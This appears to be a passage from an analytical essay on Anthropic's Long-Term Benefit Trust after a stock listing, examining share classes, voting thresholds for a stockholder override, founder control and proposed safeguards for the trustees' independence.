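Stockholders might also change the Trust's aim. The trustees serve the same public purpose as the company, and Anthropic has changed that purpose before. In charters that Stein-Perlman had shared online, Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version referred to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and did not mention the long term.

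The founders have enough votes today to give stockholder approval to such a charter amendment, but on a full board they would also need the support of at least one director elected by the Trust. The trustees would then have to serve the new purpose only if the Trust Agreement defines that purpose by referring to the charter rather than in its own words.

### Who can vote now

The old thresholds could not apply as written after the listing, because they counted the Series A and other preferred stock separately and the listed company has only five classes of common stock. The Trust Agreement and the new charter now set the rules for changing the Trust.

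The cover of Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give a threshold for changing the Trust or list the matters on which employees can vote their Class E stock. Mowshowitz summarized the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust, without giving a threshold or explaining what overruling would involve.

He could mean the designated board seat, since the nominating committee can send a dispute over that seat to an employee vote. The reading is correct in this narrow sense, provided the founders can persuade both the committee and the employees. They would not need to amend the Trust Agreement.

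A broader interpretation is that founders and employees together can amend or abolish the Trust. Class E stock pays nothing and its holders vote on very few matters, but an override could well be one of them. This would also explain why founders can't hold the stock, since they would otherwise vote in both of the groups that are supposed to agree. But the existence of Class E is weak evidence for this interpretation, because the designated seat might have been reason enough to create it.

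If the broader reading is right, the listing changed the purpose of the failsafe. Morley and colleagues said in 2023 that it safeguarded the interests of stockholders, who had funded the company. A vote by founders and employees would instead protect people who work at Anthropic from the outsiders meant to check them.

Giving employees this vote still has some merit. They often know more about the company's safety practices than investors do, and some would probably resign over a reckless decision. An override that needed their approval would also be hard to carry out quietly, so the trustees would have time to argue against it.

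Employees wouldn't be independent judges here, though, just as they wouldn't be in a dispute over the designated seat. Rijo reports that they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so an engineer who left over a safety dispute and joined another AI company would also lose the vote. And if Anthropic distributes the stock in proportion to seniority, a few hundred senior employees could outvote thousands of others.

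### The founders' 50.1% in numbers

All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders' Class F share carries the rest. Who controls a vote to change the Trust therefore depends heavily on whether the change counts as a general matter.

Suppose that it does and that the rule requires 75% of all general votes. The founders' share supplies 50.1 percentage points, so they need another 24.9, or about half of the Class A stock's 49.9 points. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, none of which is the listed company's actual rule.

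| Share of the general vote needed | Class A votes needed on top of the Class F share | Other investors' Class A votes needed, if the founders own a seventh |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | None |
| Two thirds | 33% | 22% |
| 75% | 50% | 42% |
| 85% | 70% | 65% |

The last column allows for the founders' own Class A stock. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders have about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion together, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in all. Amazon, Google and the company's Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of those as Class N stock. That leaves at most 11.4 billion Class A shares, so the founders own roughly a seventh of them. Their fraction will fall as they give stock away.

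Public investors could not override the trustees without the founders under any of these thresholds, because all the Class A stock together carries 49.9% of the vote. They might be able to block an override, which would take slightly more than half of the Class A stock at a 75% threshold and about 30% at an 85% threshold.

If the founders can't form a majority, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with 80% support from Class A would then have 80% of the total vote and would pass a 75% threshold. This is the most plausible way for public investors to override the trustees under a general vote, but it requires the investors to be unusually united and the founders to be divided.

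If the rule instead requires separate approval from the Class F and Class E stock, public investors have no vote on it, and the founders would need only the employees' support. If the rule counts only Class A stock, the founders would have about a seventh of the votes, and investors would have the power that people usually imagine a stockholder override gives them.

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, so in each case they can neither help override the trustees nor block an override. The exception is a change that would harm Class N itself, which would give that class a separate vote under Delaware law.

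Class N stock generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, so Amazon could create many new votes by selling its stake, although the buyers would cast them. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power and could use that to put pressure on it. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over Anthropic's financing, but that this doesn't show any of them has used those rights as leverage.

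The listing may therefore have changed who can override the Trust more than any edit to the Trust Agreement could. If the supermajority counted general votes, the new Class F share immediately gave the founders half of those votes.

### If the founders leave or the Trust's stock ends

Anthropic justifies founder control by saying the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to an early copy of the filing quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. Because this argument is about particular people, it makes sense that their share lapses if Founder LLC has fewer than three of them for 90 days.

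Control could become very concentrated before then. Four of seven founders make a majority, but if only three remained, and a majority means a majority of those remaining, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

Two remaining founders who expected to lose their share might also try to use it to weaken the Trust before the 90 days ended. They would probably fail if they needed the employees' approval or many Class A votes. The danger would be much greater if the founders could carry out an override alone.

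After the share lapses, Class A stock has all the general votes. Investors would then control an override that depended on the general vote, as originally intended, but it might still be very hard to use. Suppose holders of 80% of the Class A stock vote. If the rule requires 75% of all outstanding votes, about 94% of the votes cast must be in favor. If it requires 85%, the proposal fails even if the vote is unanimous.

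Alternatively, the rule may name the Class F stock directly. Once that stock was gone, nobody could then override the trustees unless the charter or the Trust Agreement provided a substitute. Mowshowitz's prediction that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave depends a good deal on which rule applies.

An override could also end the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, as KSL reported, but the Trust would no longer elect any of them. If its four seats passed to a general stockholder vote, as is usual in a company without special classes of stock, control of the board would depend on whether the founders still had their share.

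| | The Trust keeps its stock | The Trust's stock has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **The founders keep their share** | The Trust elects four directors and the founders can elect three | The founders could elect all seven |
| **The founders' share has lapsed** | The Trust elects four directors and Class A investors elect three | Class A investors could elect all seven, over several years because of staggered terms |

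The founders would therefore gain more than anyone else if the Trust ended while they held their share. They would go from three board seats to seven, and outsiders would no longer choose the board's majority. This is a good reason to keep the founders from ending the Trust alone, even if one trusts all seven of them.

Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which reduces their financial incentive to override the Trust. But the 20% they could keep was worth about $4 billion per person at the offering price, and giving stock away doesn't reduce the power of the Class F share.

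### A threat that nobody has carried out

There is no public record of stockholders using the override or threatening to. But Stein-Perlman warned in 2024 that the threat of an override alone might keep the trustees from opposing stockholders.

Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the article on Ben & Jerry's, sees the same effect as the best feature of the design. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports his view that a supermajority of investors can end the Trust and remove the directors it elected. He expects trustees to back off if investors strongly dislike a plan, because the trustees don't want to lose their positions. Trustees could push the company in some direction but "can't go too far".

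Fried was speaking in June 2026, before Anthropic made its prospectus public. The mechanism he described still works, but the threat probably now comes from different people. If the founders' shares count in the vote, trustees have to worry mainly about Dario Amodei and the other founders rather than Wall Street. A threat from management is worse for the trustees' independence than one from investors, because part of their job is to check management.

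Even trustees who care only about the mission could be swayed by the threat of an override. Suppose they value delaying a dangerous model at 10 units of public benefit and the Trust's future work at 100, and would lose both if stockholders overrode them. With a 5% chance of an override, the delay is worth 9.5 units on average and the expected loss of future work is 5, so they should go ahead. With a 15% chance, the figures are 8.5 and 15, so they should give way. The break-even point is a chance of about 9%.

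These figures are invented, but they show why a fairly unlikely override can matter. Trustees might give way this year to keep their influence for a more important dispute, then do the same next year, and the public would see only that the trustees and the company agreed.

The threat to overrule the Trust also has limits, because carrying it out would embarrass a company that describes the Trust on the cover of its prospectus. Some employees and customers might leave. If founders tried it during a dispute over a dangerous model, they would draw attention to the risk the trustees had complained about. Trustees who knew this could be bolder than the legal rules suggest. But employees might side with management, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, when their revolt helped the chief executive against the directors.

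Fried acknowledges that nobody has tested Anthropic's arrangement. He thinks others might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years.

We think a failsafe is defensible, but one that founders and employees can use at any time, for any reason, would take away much of the Trust's independence. The main arguments for a failsafe are that the design may have faults and that the trustees may go badly wrong. Correcting a faulty design can usually wait a year. Anthropic could therefore require two votes, held a year apart, and let the trustees publish their objections and keep electing directors until the second vote. Management then couldn't use the failsafe to quickly win an argument about a particular model.

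A year's delay would be too long if trustees were about to do serious harm. Anthropic could allow a faster route if a Delaware judge found that the trustees had probably broken their duties. It could also require approval from a majority of Class A investors other than the founders, so that the people the trustees oversee could not remove the Trust without outside support.
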